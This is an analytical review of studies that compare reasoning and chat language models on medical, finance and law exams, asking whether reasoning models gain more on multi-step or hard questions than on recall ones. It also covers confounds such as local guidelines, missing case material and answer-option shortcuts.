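In five of the six comparisons, the reasoning model improves on the chat model more on reasoning questions than on recall questions. The scores are far from 100%, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain this. At least for the OpenAI pair, the pattern also holds when gains are measured in odds instead of percentage points. On single-answer questions, o3's odds of a right answer are 1.6 times GPT-4o's for recall and 2.0 times for reasoning. For the DeepSeek pair, the gains on single-answer recall and reasoning questions differ by only 2.3 points, which could easily be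 chance.

This is some of the better evidence for the account, but it is not clear that reasoning training produced the extra gain. Across the collection, about 80% of the single-answer recall questions stand alone, while 83% of the reasoning questions come with a description of a patient, so the newer models may just be better at reading a case. The chat models also had instructions to think step by step, so the comparison is between a prompted chain of thought and a trained one.

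Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked the open-ended answers and gave zero to any that did not follow the expected format. DeepSeek-V3 trailed GPT-4o by 17 points on these questions, although it beat GPT-4o on the single-answer ones. Some of R1's large gain over V3 may therefore come from following the format more often.

### Two companies' models on kidney questions

*Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* (Kitano, Masaki and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful analysis of whether gains depend on the kind of question. It used 209 questions that the Japanese Society of Nephrology set between 2014 and 2023 for specialists renewing their certification. The pass mark is 60%. Two of the researchers labelled 108 questions as recall, 56 as interpretation and 45 as problem-solving, following a scheme for Japan's national medical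 exam. They also marked each question as general or clinical and recorded whether it had an image. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they disagreed.

In 2025, Kitano and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave every model the same short Japanese prompt, which asked for an answer and an explanation, and ran each question once.

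| | Recall (108) | Interpretation (56) | Problem-solving (45) | All (209) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 91.1% | 87.6% |
| Gain in points | 15.7 | 16.1 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 76.8% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Gain in points | 24.1 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 21.1 |

The OpenAI pair fits the account, with its largest gain on problem-solving, but the Google pair does not, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gained most on recall. Each group has few questions, though. GPT-5 correctly answered 11 more of the 45 problem-solving questions than GPT-4o. If it had answered seven more instead of 11, its gain on problem-solving would have been the same as on recall.

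To test the differences formally, Kitano and colleagues used a logistic mixed model. This is a regression that predicts the odds of a right answer while allowing for the fact that some questions are harder than others. They had decided in advance to test whether the gain depended on the cognitive level of the question (recall, interpretation or problem-solving), on whether it was general or clinical, and on whether it had an image. With two pairs of models, that makes six tests of interaction:

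| P value for an interaction with | GPT-5 over GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro over 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive level | 0.334 | 0.026 |
| General or clinical | 0.007 | 0.118 |
| Image or no image | 0.219 | 0.786 |

For OpenAI's models, the gain did not detectably depend on cognitive level, the label closest to the distinction between recall and reasoning. Google's models gained more on recall questions, contrary to the account. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of answering correctly were 7.28 times those of its older counterpart on recall questions and 2.56 times on interpretation questions. With six tests, a common correction for chance findings lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The Google result does not meet this threshold, and only OpenAI's larger gain on clinical questions narrowly does.

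That clinical result looks larger in the regression than in the raw scores. Kitano and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's odds of answering correctly were 13.94 times GPT-4o's on clinical questions and 5.00 times on general ones. GPT-5 scored 21 percentage points higher on clinical questions and 14 points higher on general ones, and the raw percentages give odds ratios of only 3.5 and 2.7. The gap arises partly because the regression compares the models at a fixed level of question difficulty, which tends to give larger odds ratios than pooled scores do. The 13.94 estimate also applies only to clinical questions that have no image and need only recall, so it is weak evidence about how well GPT-5 reasons through a difficult case.

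The reasoning models' gains on recall matter as much as the differences between categories. Both companies' newer reasoning models improved by more than 15 points on questions that two specialists thought a candidate could answer from memory. Across the whole exam, both newer models correctly answered 25 questions that both older models missed, and there were no questions that both older models answered correctly and both newer models missed.

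### How much a newer chat model gains by itself

All of these pairs are difficult to interpret because the newer model differs from the older one in much more than its reasoning. Developers may have made it larger, changed its design, trained it on more or later text, and corrected it more thoroughly afterward. Kitano and colleagues acknowledge this and call their study a comparison of particular model versions, not a test of reasoning ability.

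An earlier study of the same 209 questions gives an idea of how much this matters. Noda, Yuasa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of o1 pro and GPT-4 in Self-Assessment Questions for Nephrology Board*, tested GPT-4 and o1 pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, in December 2024. GPT-4 scored 49.1% on recall, 50.0% on interpretation and 57.8% on problem-solving. The scores for o1 pro were 83.3%, 75.0% and 84.4%. The numbers of questions in each category match those in the later study, so GPT-4o's scores can go beside these:

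| Gain in points | Recall | Interpretation | Problem-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over GPT-4 (both chat models) | 24.1 | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| o1 pro over GPT-4 | 34.3 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| o1 pro over GPT-4o | 10.2 | 8.9 | 17.8 |

Against GPT-4, o1 pro gains most on recall. Against GPT-4o, it gains most on problem-solving. The reasoning model and the questions are the same in both cases, so the apparent dissociation depends on which chat model one picks as the baseline. (The comparison is not exact, because Noda and colleagues used the ChatGPT website and Kitano and colleagues used OpenAI's programming interface some months later.)

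Newer training data may account for some of this. Noda and colleagues report that GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021 and o1 pro's in October 2023. A model trained on two more years of medical text should recall more facts, even without a reasoning stage.

Noda and colleagues also found that o1 pro's lead did not extend to 23 questions about water, electrolytes and acid–base balance, on which it and GPT-4 each got 17 right. They had expected a large gain because such questions often require a doctor to apply physiological rules in order. GPT-5 later got 22 right on the same topic, and GPT-4o got 14. Neither result is strong evidence alone because there were so few questions, but reasoning models did not reliably outscore chat models on these multi-step questions.

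Comparing models from different companies makes the problem worse. Simsek, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, put five models from early 2025 into two groups. The reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 81.5%. The chat models, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 75.8%. But GPT-4o scored 81.7%, higher than DeepSeek-R1's 79.0%. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 68.5%, the reasoning models' lead shrinks from 5.7 points to about two.

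Simsek and colleagues put questions that need two steps of reasoning in a separate category, where the reasoning models' advantage was not significant. It was significant on "bait-and-switch" questions, which tempt the reader towards a wrong answer, and on questions about therapy. These two results are less certain than they look. The researchers asked each question five times, and the width of their margins of error implies that they counted every answer as separate evidence. But each model gave the same answer all five times to at least 94.6% of the questions.

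### The DeepSeek pair

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 make a better comparison. According to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, both have 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) and start from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. This removes two of the largest confounds, model size and initial training text. The later training still differs in content as well as in its emphasis on reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 1.5 million examples of reasoning and conversation. For R1, it used a small set of worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, and also added about 800,000 synthetic examples.

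He, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From algorithms to operating room*, tested this pair, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 5,647 practice questions for China's attending anaesthesiologist exam. They finished testing by February 2025. Two anaesthesiologists labelled each question as first-order (simple recall or judging whether a statement is true) or high-order (requiring, for example, a diagnosis or the application of a guideline). They also recorded whether the answer depended on details of a patient. The two agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

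| | First-order (3,109) | High-order (2,538) | No patient case (3,794) | Patient case (1,853) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 68.2% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 53.1% | 54.7% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |

R1 gained 18.0 points over V3 on first-order questions and 17.7 on high-order ones. V3 had scored almost the same on both kinds, so neither had more room for improvement, and the result is the same in points or odds. The margin of error on the difference between the two gains is at most about plus or minus 3.5 points. Of the studies here, this comes closest to a fair test of whether a reasoning model gains more on reasoning questions, and R1's gain on them was no larger.

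R1 gained 20.7 points on questions with a patient case and 16.5 on the rest, a difference of about two standard errors. But GPT-4 also gained more over GPT-3.5 on questions with a case (18.9 points) than on the rest (13.1), and both are chat models. Newer models in general, not only reasoning models, seem to handle cases better.

R1's scores fell by only 0.1 points on patient cases and 0.7 points on high-order questions. These small drops give little support to He and colleagues' conclusion that all four models struggled with clinical scenarios and advanced reasoning.

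The same study's error counts may help explain why R1 did better on recall. Two authors sorted each model's wrong answers by cause. From V3 to R1, logical errors fell 47%, from 1,077 to 569, and factual errors fell 38%, from 1,055 to 650. If both models learned the same facts in their initial training, the drop in factual errors suggests that the reasoning stage also helped R1 find facts it already had, or notice and reject wrong ones. That stage may also have added some facts. These counts are only suggestive, because it is hard to tell from a written explanation whether a wrong answer began with a bad inference or a bad fact.

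DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored much closer together on an easier exam, China's 2021 medical licensing exam, in *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). R1 scored 96% and V3 93%. R1 led by 2.7 points on questions about a patient's case and 3.2 on the others, though with scores this high a ceiling effect could hide a real difference. OpenAI's reasoning models had no significant lead over GPT-4o. On the 294 case questions, o3-mini got 225 right, while o1 pro and GPT-4o each got 220. On the other 306, both reasoning models got 230 and GPT-4o got 232.

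The newest comparison found almost no difference between the DeepSeek models' scores. *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China's National Medical Licensing Examination* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested updated versions of both models, from spring 2025, on all 11,400 questions from 19 years of the exam. R1 scored 91.2% and V3 scored 91.1%. Both models got the same 715 questions wrong. Only R1 was right on another 299, and only V3 was right on another 284.

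This does not show that reasoning training is useless in medicine, for at least two reasons. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning techniques from R1 to improve the newer V3, so the chat model had also been influenced by reasoning training. Liao and colleagues also uploaded the questions in files of 150 and asked for answers and explanations for a whole file at once, which may have left the reasoning model little room to work on each question. They did not label the questions as recall or reasoning.

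Licensing exams may now be too easy to show how chat and reasoning models differ on recall and reasoning questions. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four reasoning models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam.

### Facts that are true in one country

Some exam questions defeat models because the expected answer depends on where the exam takes place. All four models in the nephrology study missed the same 15 questions, and Kitano and colleagues found that many of these concerned Japanese guidelines or statistics. They give four examples:

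- The models counted obesity as a major risk factor for people with high blood pressure, as international standards do. The Japanese guideline of 2019 leaves it out of its main risk tiers.
- They expected anaemia to worsen as kidney disease advances. A Japanese survey had found that about half of patients with advanced disease who were not on dialysis reached the target haemoglobin level.
- They relied on general cancer statistics for a question about dialysis patients. In Japan's registry, cancers of the urinary and genital organs are the most common kind among men on dialysis.
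- They did not know that one Japanese study attributed about 40% of cardiovascular deaths to high blood pressure.

A model cannot work out which risk factors a committee in Tokyo chose to list, however long its chain of thought. Longer reasoning could even make a wrong answer more likely, since the general medical principle in the anaemia question leads away from the keyed answer. The paper's explanations for these errors are interpretations of the models' answers, but they fit all four examples well.

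In a study of radiation oncology in China, *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of failure on a larger scale. They tested two Chinese and two American models in November 2025 on 562 practice questions for a national exam. Two senior oncologists labelled 346 of the questions as recall and 216 as reasoning, with a kappa of 0.82. Qwen 3 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 85.26% on recall and 87.96% on reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 scored 71.39% on recall and 81.02% on reasoning, a statistically significant difference.

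Zhou and colleagues describe this as a "reasoning-recall dissociation" in international models, meaning that the models could reason but lacked local knowledge. This pattern is the opposite of the common account, and only one of the two international models showed it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on recall (84.39%) than on reasoning (79.63%), although the difference was not significant. Its recall score was less than a percentage point below Qwen's, so foreign models did not necessarily lack Chinese medical knowledge.

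Gemini led GPT-5 by 13 points on recall, and GPT-5 led on reasoning, which is close to the crossover needed for a double dissociation. But GPT-5's lead was only three questions out of 216, far too few to rule out chance. Even a clearer crossover would be weak evidence about the effects of reasoning training, because Zhou and colleagues grouped the models by country, not by whether they reason before answering.

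To find out why GPT-5 did badly, the researchers examined its 140 wrong answers, setting aside 64 with missing or unclear explanations. They attributed 33 of the remaining 76 to differences between Chinese and international guidelines and 16 to the use of foreign statistics, together 64.5% of the 76. For instance, GPT-5 gave 40–45 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) as the dose after surgery for seminoma, a testicular cancer, while the Chinese answer was 20–30. It also gave the American figure for head and neck tumours as a share of all cancers, less than 5%, when the exam's answer was 5–10%.

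Zhou and colleagues counted factual mistakes and faulty logic together in the other 27 errors, so that number doesn't measure bad reasoning. Their example, GPT-5's choice of "oat cell" as the most common type of small cell lung cancer, is a matter of terminology. The share of local errors is also uncertain, because the causes of the 64 errors they left out are unknown. Even so, the 49 local errors amount to almost 9% of the exam, and GPT-5 would have closed most of its gap with Qwen if it had answered those questions correctly.

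Language explains little of this. After a specialist translated the questions into English, GPT-5's score rose by only one point, and Gemini's did not change. The prompt had also told the models to follow Chinese guidelines, which ruled out answers based on international ones. On the licensing exam, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that translating the questions into English raised GPT-4o's score from 75.3% to 83.5%. Scores rose by 8.8 points on patient cases and 7.5 on other questions. Language and a lack of local knowledge can therefore both lower scores on either kind of question. On the question about the seminoma dose, for example, a model might read the case correctly and make every inference that the label "reasoning" implies, but still lose the mark because it gives the wrong dose.

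### The three claims

These studies give fair support to the claim that chat models do well on common facts. DeepSeek-V3 scored 93% on the licensing exam questions without a patient case, and even GPT-3.5 scored 90% on the physics questions in Brazil. Chat models did far worse on specialist recall. GPT-4, for example, scored 49% in nephrology. Specialist facts may be rarer in the training text, which would explain the lower scores, but none of these researchers measured how rare the facts were.

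The claim that chat models do worse on rare facts is better supported than the claim that they do worse on questions with several steps. The errors on Japanese and Chinese guidelines are failures to produce a particular fact, however the question was labelled. The evidence on questions with several steps is mixed. Chat models scored lower on reasoning questions in MediQAl, but DeepSeek-V3 did equally well on recall and reasoning questions in anaesthesiology, and GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on problem-solving than on recall in nephrology.

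Reasoning models usually scored higher than older chat models, often by a wide margin. They also improved on recall questions, and whether they gained more on reasoning questions depended on the exam and the baseline. There was no extra gain when the reasoning and chat models shared a base model and the chat model scored equally well on both kinds of question. These results don't rule out the claim that reasoning models gain most on hard questions, because the label "reasoning" doesn't measure difficulty.

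## Whether hard questions are the ones that need more steps

According to the third claim in the common account, reasoning models improve on chat models most where the questions are hard. Needing many steps is only one of at least four ways a question can be hard. Many human candidates may get it wrong, many models may get it wrong, or it may depend on obscure content, such as a long-tail fact (one that appears rarely in a model's training text).

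Questions that are hard for models may be easy for people, and vice versa. A specialist in Tokyo might find the questions about Japanese guidelines easy, though every model in the nephrology study got them wrong. A tired candidate may get a bond valuation with eight lines of arithmetic wrong, while a model may solve it easily.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI tutors ready for the TCM classroom?*, tested seven models on 7,903 questions from China's licensing exam for practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine. They call a question's cognitive level (the kind of mental operation it needs) and its difficulty (measured by the share of right answers it gets) "related but distinct". In their data, questions at higher cognitive levels were mostly harder. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, for example, scored 92.35% on questions about single facts, 80.45% on short cases and 77.89% on complex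 clinical scenarios.

Obscure content lowered scores at least as much as complex scenarios did. The models did worst on the classics, which are ancient medical texts in classical Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat scored 58.43% on them, compared with 62.78% on the complex scenarios. Only one of the seven models correctly answered a question about why an illness in an ancient treatise brings a faint pulse and constant sleepiness. Yang and colleagues blame superficial keyword matching, but a student who had memorised the standard commentary could presumably answer in one step. The researchers also capped answers to these questions at 100 tokens, or a few dozen words. That left little room to write out steps, so the lower scores on cases don't show how models would do with a long chain of thought.

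### Difficulty as the share of models that fail

In *FinExam-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty for models directly. They collected 10,198 practice questions for two finance qualifications, the three-level CFA and the two-part Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certification. CFA questions have three answer options and FRM questions have four. In results published in August 2026, 17 models answered every question.

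Ten of the models ran on their providers' servers and seven ran on the researchers' own machines. Five of those seven specialised in finance. For each question, Lin and colleagues calculated the share of each group that answered correctly and averaged the two. A question is Easy if the average is at least two-thirds, Hard if it is at most one-third, and Medium otherwise. For example, if six of the ten server models and two of the seven local ones answer correctly, the average of 60% and 29% is about 44%, so the question is Medium. This rule produced 6,578 Easy, 2,183 Medium and 1,437 Hard questions.

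As with MedXpertQA, a model would look unfairly weak on questions chosen partly for its own mistakes, so the researchers recalculated the bands for each model from the answers of the other 16. The correction is incomplete, because seven of the 17 models come from OpenAI and three of those are versions of GPT-5.6. The answers of two of these versions still affect which questions count as Hard for the third, which would make it look unfairly weak if the three tend to make the same mistakes.

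This study has no question-by-question scores from human candidates, so exam stage has to stand in for human difficulty. Exam stage is weakly associated with the bands (Cramér's V = 0.174, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for perfect association). CFA Level II has a larger share of Hard questions (25.5%) than Level III (19.9%), although candidates take Level III last.

The bands allow a test of the third claim, by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6-Sol, a reasoning model from 2026.

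| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.68% | 45.75% | 15.42% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 98.09% | 81.97% | 30.14% |
| Gain in points | 10.4 | 36.2 | 14.7 |
| Odds ratio | 7.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The gain is largest on Medium questions when measured in percentage points and on Easy questions when measured in odds. The choice of scale changes which group gains most, as it does for recall and reasoning questions, but Hard questions don't gain the most on either scale.

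The peak on Medium questions probably has little to do with reasoning. A question is Medium when the models disagree about it, so Medium questions give a strong model the most chances to beat an average one. When the comparison starts from a weaker model, the peak moves to Easy questions. GPT-4o scores 23.5 points higher than Hawkish-8B, a small finance model, on Easy questions and 9.7 points higher on Medium ones, but 2.4 points lower on Hard ones. Since GPT-4o is a chat model, a general rise in ability, which shows up first on easier questions, is enough to explain this pattern.

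The Hard scores are strange. Random guessing would earn about 32%, and only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 34.68%. DeepSeek-R1 and Hawkish-8B scored almost the same, 18.28% and 17.86%, though a test of difficulty should separate them, since R1 leads by 80% to 52% on the whole set.

### Questions with missing information

Most of the Hard questions were hard because the text the models received lacked information needed to work out the answer. In the later CFA exams, several questions often share a case description or a table, and a question can lose this material when someone splits the set into separate records. Lin and colleagues restored the material where they could and flagged the questions where they couldn't. One of them then checked all 1,437 Hard questions by hand and found that 1,065 lacked an exhibit or case text that the answer required.

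If a question asks for a bond's price and the coupon rate is in a missing table, reasoning cannot recover the rate. The whole set has 2,573 incomplete questions, and the published totals imply that GPT-5.6-Sol still answered about 53% of them correctly and GPT-4o about 42%. Lin and colleagues mention partial clues, luck and earlier exposure to the questions as possible reasons.

On the full set, which includes incomplete questions, every model scored lower on CFA Level II than on Level III. On the 7,625 complete questions, the scores of all ten server models fell from Level I to Level II to Level III, the order in which candidates take the exams. GPT-5.6-Sol, for instance, scored 96.8%, 93.9% and 89.6%. Every model also scored higher on the first part of the FRM exam than on the second. The weak link between stage and difficulty on the full set was therefore partly due to missing tables and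 cases.

Counting only complete questions also changes the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6-Sol. On the 372 complete Hard questions, GPT-4o scored 12.90% and GPT-5.6-Sol 39.52%, a gain of 26.6 points. On all the other complete questions together, the score rose from about 82% to 98%, or 16.6 points, calculated from the published figures. The reasoning model, GPT-5.6-Sol, therefore gained more points on the Hard questions, but the odds of a correct answer rose less on them, by a factor of 4.4 compared with about 12 on the others. Two years of other improvements also separate the models, so even the larger gain in points may owe little to reasoning.

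### What makes the complete questions hard

Guessing would score 30.4% on the 372 complete Hard questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 54.57%, and only two other models, both versions of GPT-5.6, did better than guessing. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI reasoning model with freely downloadable weights, scored 5.65%. Hawkish-8B, the weakest model across all the complete questions, scored 12.37%.

A score of 6% is lower than ignorance alone would produce. Selection explains part of this, because a question enters this group only if most models fail it, and Lin and colleagues here used the bands that count each model's own answers. But the models also made the same mistakes. On the typical question, 92% of the wrong answers went to one option, whereas random choice among the wrong options would put about 60% on the most popular one. On 148 questions, every model that was wrong chose the same option.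 Hawkish-8B may have done better than GPT-OSS-120B because its errors were more scattered, and so it chose the right answer more often.

Lin and colleagues point out that examiners design wrong options around plausible mistakes, so models can converge on one without sharing any internal flaw. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because when the key is wrong and most models are right, the question looks Hard and the models appear to agree on a wrong option. The reviewers checked every key and corrected 36, but even a 1% error rate among the complete questions would leave 76 bad keys, most of which would fall in a group of only 372 questions. Models also chose option C too often and option A too rarely on these questions, which suggests that some answers depended on position.

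The question types in this group matter most for the idea that multi-step questions are hard. Calculations with numerical options make up 20% of the whole set, but 46% of the Hard questions with missing information and only 6% of the complete Hard questions. These shares imply that about 490 of the roughly 510 Hard calculation questions were missing information. Calculations are nearly twice as common in the full Hard band as in the exams overall, so anyone who looked only at that band could easily conclude that models are bad at them.

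Among the complete Hard questions, 53% ask for a judgement or a fine distinction, compared with 44% in the whole set, so long arithmetic is rarely what makes a complete question hard for these models. Questions of judgement can still take several steps, such as when they require weighing two similar rules against a client's circumstances. No single type of question explains the failures, since average accuracy on the complete Hard questions was between 17% and 22% for every type the researchers examined.

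### Whether a missing formula was the problem

Models might also fail because they don't know the right formula. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving models formulas, written as short programs, from a library built for an earlier set of finance questions. The models were DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned in text, and GPT-4o, which wrote and ran a program for each question. One retrieval method searched the library and had a language model pick out the relevant formulas. The other also followed links between related formulas.

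| | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers spoiled | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, search | 505 | 538 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1, search and links | 509 | 500 | +0.09 |
| GPT-4o, search | 427 | 557 | −1.27 |
| GPT-4o, search and links | 527 | 660 | −1.30 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the formulas rescued about as many answers as they spoiled. GPT-4o lost slightly but significantly. The results on the complete questions were similar, so missing tables don't account for the failure. (Some answers would probably have changed in both directions if the models had just tried each question twice.)

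Irrelevant formulas caused some of the harm. The search for GPT-4o found no relevant formulas for 69% of the questions. The linked method supplied three formulas anyway, and on those questions it scored 1.1 points lower than the search method, which supplied none. Where the search found exactly one relevant formula, the linked method scored 2.9 points higher. On complete questions alone, that advantage fell to 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

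The researchers then trained a simple filter to decide, from the question and GPT-4o's first attempt, when to use the linked method. On 5,088 questions held back from training, the filter chose the linked method 7.9% of the time and raised accuracy from 70.83% to 71.23%. So GPT-4o's wrong answers were rarely due to a missing formula. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of knowledge, because a library of formulas doesn't contain the rules of professional conduct or the details of an accounting standard.

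### Calculation and ethics in the CFA exams

Recent models still lose marks on questions about rules of conduct. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 980 questions from eight mock exams, supplying the case text with each question that needed it. The six models they class as reasoning models passed all three levels. The table gives the number of wrong answers in two topics when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

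| | Level I quantitative (43) | Level I ethics (81) | Level II quantitative (12) | Level II ethics (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 11 |

The reasoning models made almost no errors on quantitative methods. On Level II ethics, GPT-5, the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 4.1 missed 17% to 21% of the questions, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 missed 46%, more than GPT-4o did. There were only 24 ethics questions, so each error adds about four percentage points and the ranking of the models is uncertain. It is much clearer that the reasoning models did worse on ethics than on quantitative methods.

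Patel and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study that found quantitative topics to be the models' main weakness, and conclude that advanced reasoning models have overcome it. Their table suggests that reasoning training wasn't necessary for this. GPT-4o made no mistakes on the 43 Level I quantitative questions, and GPT-4, from 2023, made none on the 12 at Level II. Both models were prompted to write out their steps, which raised GPT-4's overall scores on these levels by 8 to 14 points. The exams had also changed, with calculations in only 39.5% of the Level I quantitative questions, compared with 70.5% in an earlier study's mock exams.

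Topics other than quantitative methods also involve calculations. At Level II, at least half the questions in six of the ten topics, including bonds, shares and derivatives, require one. GPT-4o missed 18 of the 96 questions in those six topics (19%) and 23 of the 80 in the other four (29%). GPT-5 missed 4 in the first group and 8 in the second. (The errors by topic add up to slightly fewer than the totals in the paper, so small differences mean little.) Calculation was therefore not the main weakness of either model on these exams. Many calculations need several steps, but each step follows from a standard formula and the numbers in the question.

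An ethics question can depend on a single disputed judgement. In one that GPT-5 got wrong, an analyst and a supervisor build an investment model for their own use. They show it to their employer, whose research director says it does not meet the firm's needs. They sell it to a pension manager and tell the employer about the sale. GPT-5 recalled the relevant standards and answered that both had broken them by accepting the money without written consent. According to the answer key, neither did, because they had informed the firm and offered it the model first. Patel and colleagues call this an error in applying a rule, although it could also be a failure to recall exactly when the rule requires consent.

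Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may be correct. Another question asked which of three statements about a theorem on company debt was most accurate. GPT-5 chose the one saying that a higher cost of equity exactly offsets the use of cheaper debt. The answer key gave the one saying that shareholders demand higher returns as debt rises. GPT-5 rejected that statement as part of a companion theorem, which is how textbooks usually present it. A question like this can be hard for models without being obscure or needing many steps.

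### Law exams and the number of judgements

Law exams provide another test of whether reasoning models' lead grows as questions get harder. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,537 questions in German and English from 340 exams at the University of Zurich. On questions with four answer options, all groups of models scored lower on exams from 2018 onwards than on earlier ones, and the researchers suggest that the exams became harder. Over the same period, the gap between the reasoning models and the others stayed fairly stable.

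If the later exams are harder, this counts against the third claim, which predicts a widening gap. But the only evidence that they are harder is the fall in scores, and the mix of courses changed from year to year. The pattern was also different on open-ended questions, where the reasoning models' scores fell more over time than the large chat models' did.

Fan and colleagues' legal experts expected the courses taught in German and focused on Swiss law to be more demanding than the rest. All groups of models scored lower on these courses, and the reasoning models stayed ahead. The comparison can't show whether the lower scores come from more reasoning steps or more obscure content, because Swiss law in German is probably much rarer in training text than international law in English.

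Another of their experiments comes closer to changing only the number of steps, because it keeps the facts and the law the same. It used 385 questions, each with five legal statements, and each answer option gave a different combination of statements. A model given four options can often find the right combination by judging only one or two statements, but 32 options cover every possible combination, so the model has to judge all five.

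| | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.5% | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 50.0% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share a base model, scored about the same when questions had four answer options. With 32 options, R1 led by nine points, about three times the standard error of the difference. This is good evidence for the third claim, but it comes from only one pair of models. GPT-4.1, a chat model, matched R1 with 32 options and beat o3-mini at every number of options.

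Even R1's lead may not reflect a separate skill at combining facts. If a model judges each of the five statements independently, its score with 32 options is its accuracy on a single statement raised to the fifth power. The scores of 24.9% and 16.0% would then correspond to about 76% and 69% on single statements. A lead of six or seven points on a single statement becomes nine points on all five, and the ratio of the two scores grows from 1.1 to almost 1.6. A model only slightly better at each step could therefore look much better at multi-step questions. This doesn't explain why the two models tied with four options, where R1 should still have had a small lead.

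## Seen questions and answer options as another source of high scores

DeepSeek-V3's score on Fan and colleagues' law questions fell steeply when the number of options rose from four to 32. An exam score therefore depends partly on the answer options, and it may also depend on whether the model saw the question during training. Either can lead a model to the right answer with little use of general knowledge or inference.

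Many exam questions are on the web with their answers, and a model trained on such a page may memorise the answer. On a recall question, this looks the same as knowing the fact, but the model may fail when someone asks for the same fact in other words. On a reasoning question, the model can give the remembered answer without doing the reasoning. A long patient case may be easier to recognise than a short question, because few other texts have the same mix of age, symptoms and test results.

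Answer options help because a model can choose an answer instead of producing one. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A 36-year-old woman has had regular but heavy and painful periods for years. She is tired and pale, and has a tumour the size of a four-month pregnancy. Each of the five options pairs a blood result with a diagnosis. Heavy bleeding suggests anaemia, which rules out the two options with a normal blood count. Regular periods make pregnancy unlikely, which rules out a third. Only fibroids and a simple ovarian cyst remain, so a model that would never have thought of fibroids has an even chance of guessing correctly.

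Language models can sometimes pick the right answer without seeing the question. Lasik and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which models shown only the answer options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 percentage points.

### Withholding the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested for both shortcuts on the same questions. In September 2026 they gave fourteen models 3,076 questions from four sets: MedQA (1,273), MedMCQA (1,000), PubMedQA (500) and MedBullets (303). Twelve of the models form six pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same developer. They added two other models of known size because OpenAI and Qwen don't disclose the size of their larger models.

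With the options, the best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 88.3% overall. The researchers then removed the options and asked for a written answer, which another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared with the key. They left out PubMedQA, where the answer is always yes, no or maybe. These are the scores on the remaining 2,576 questions, with the averages for each size calculated from the published figures:

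| | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six larger models | 87.3% | 57.6% | 30 |
| Six smaller models | 77.2% | 44.2% | 33 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.0% | 56.8% | 27 |
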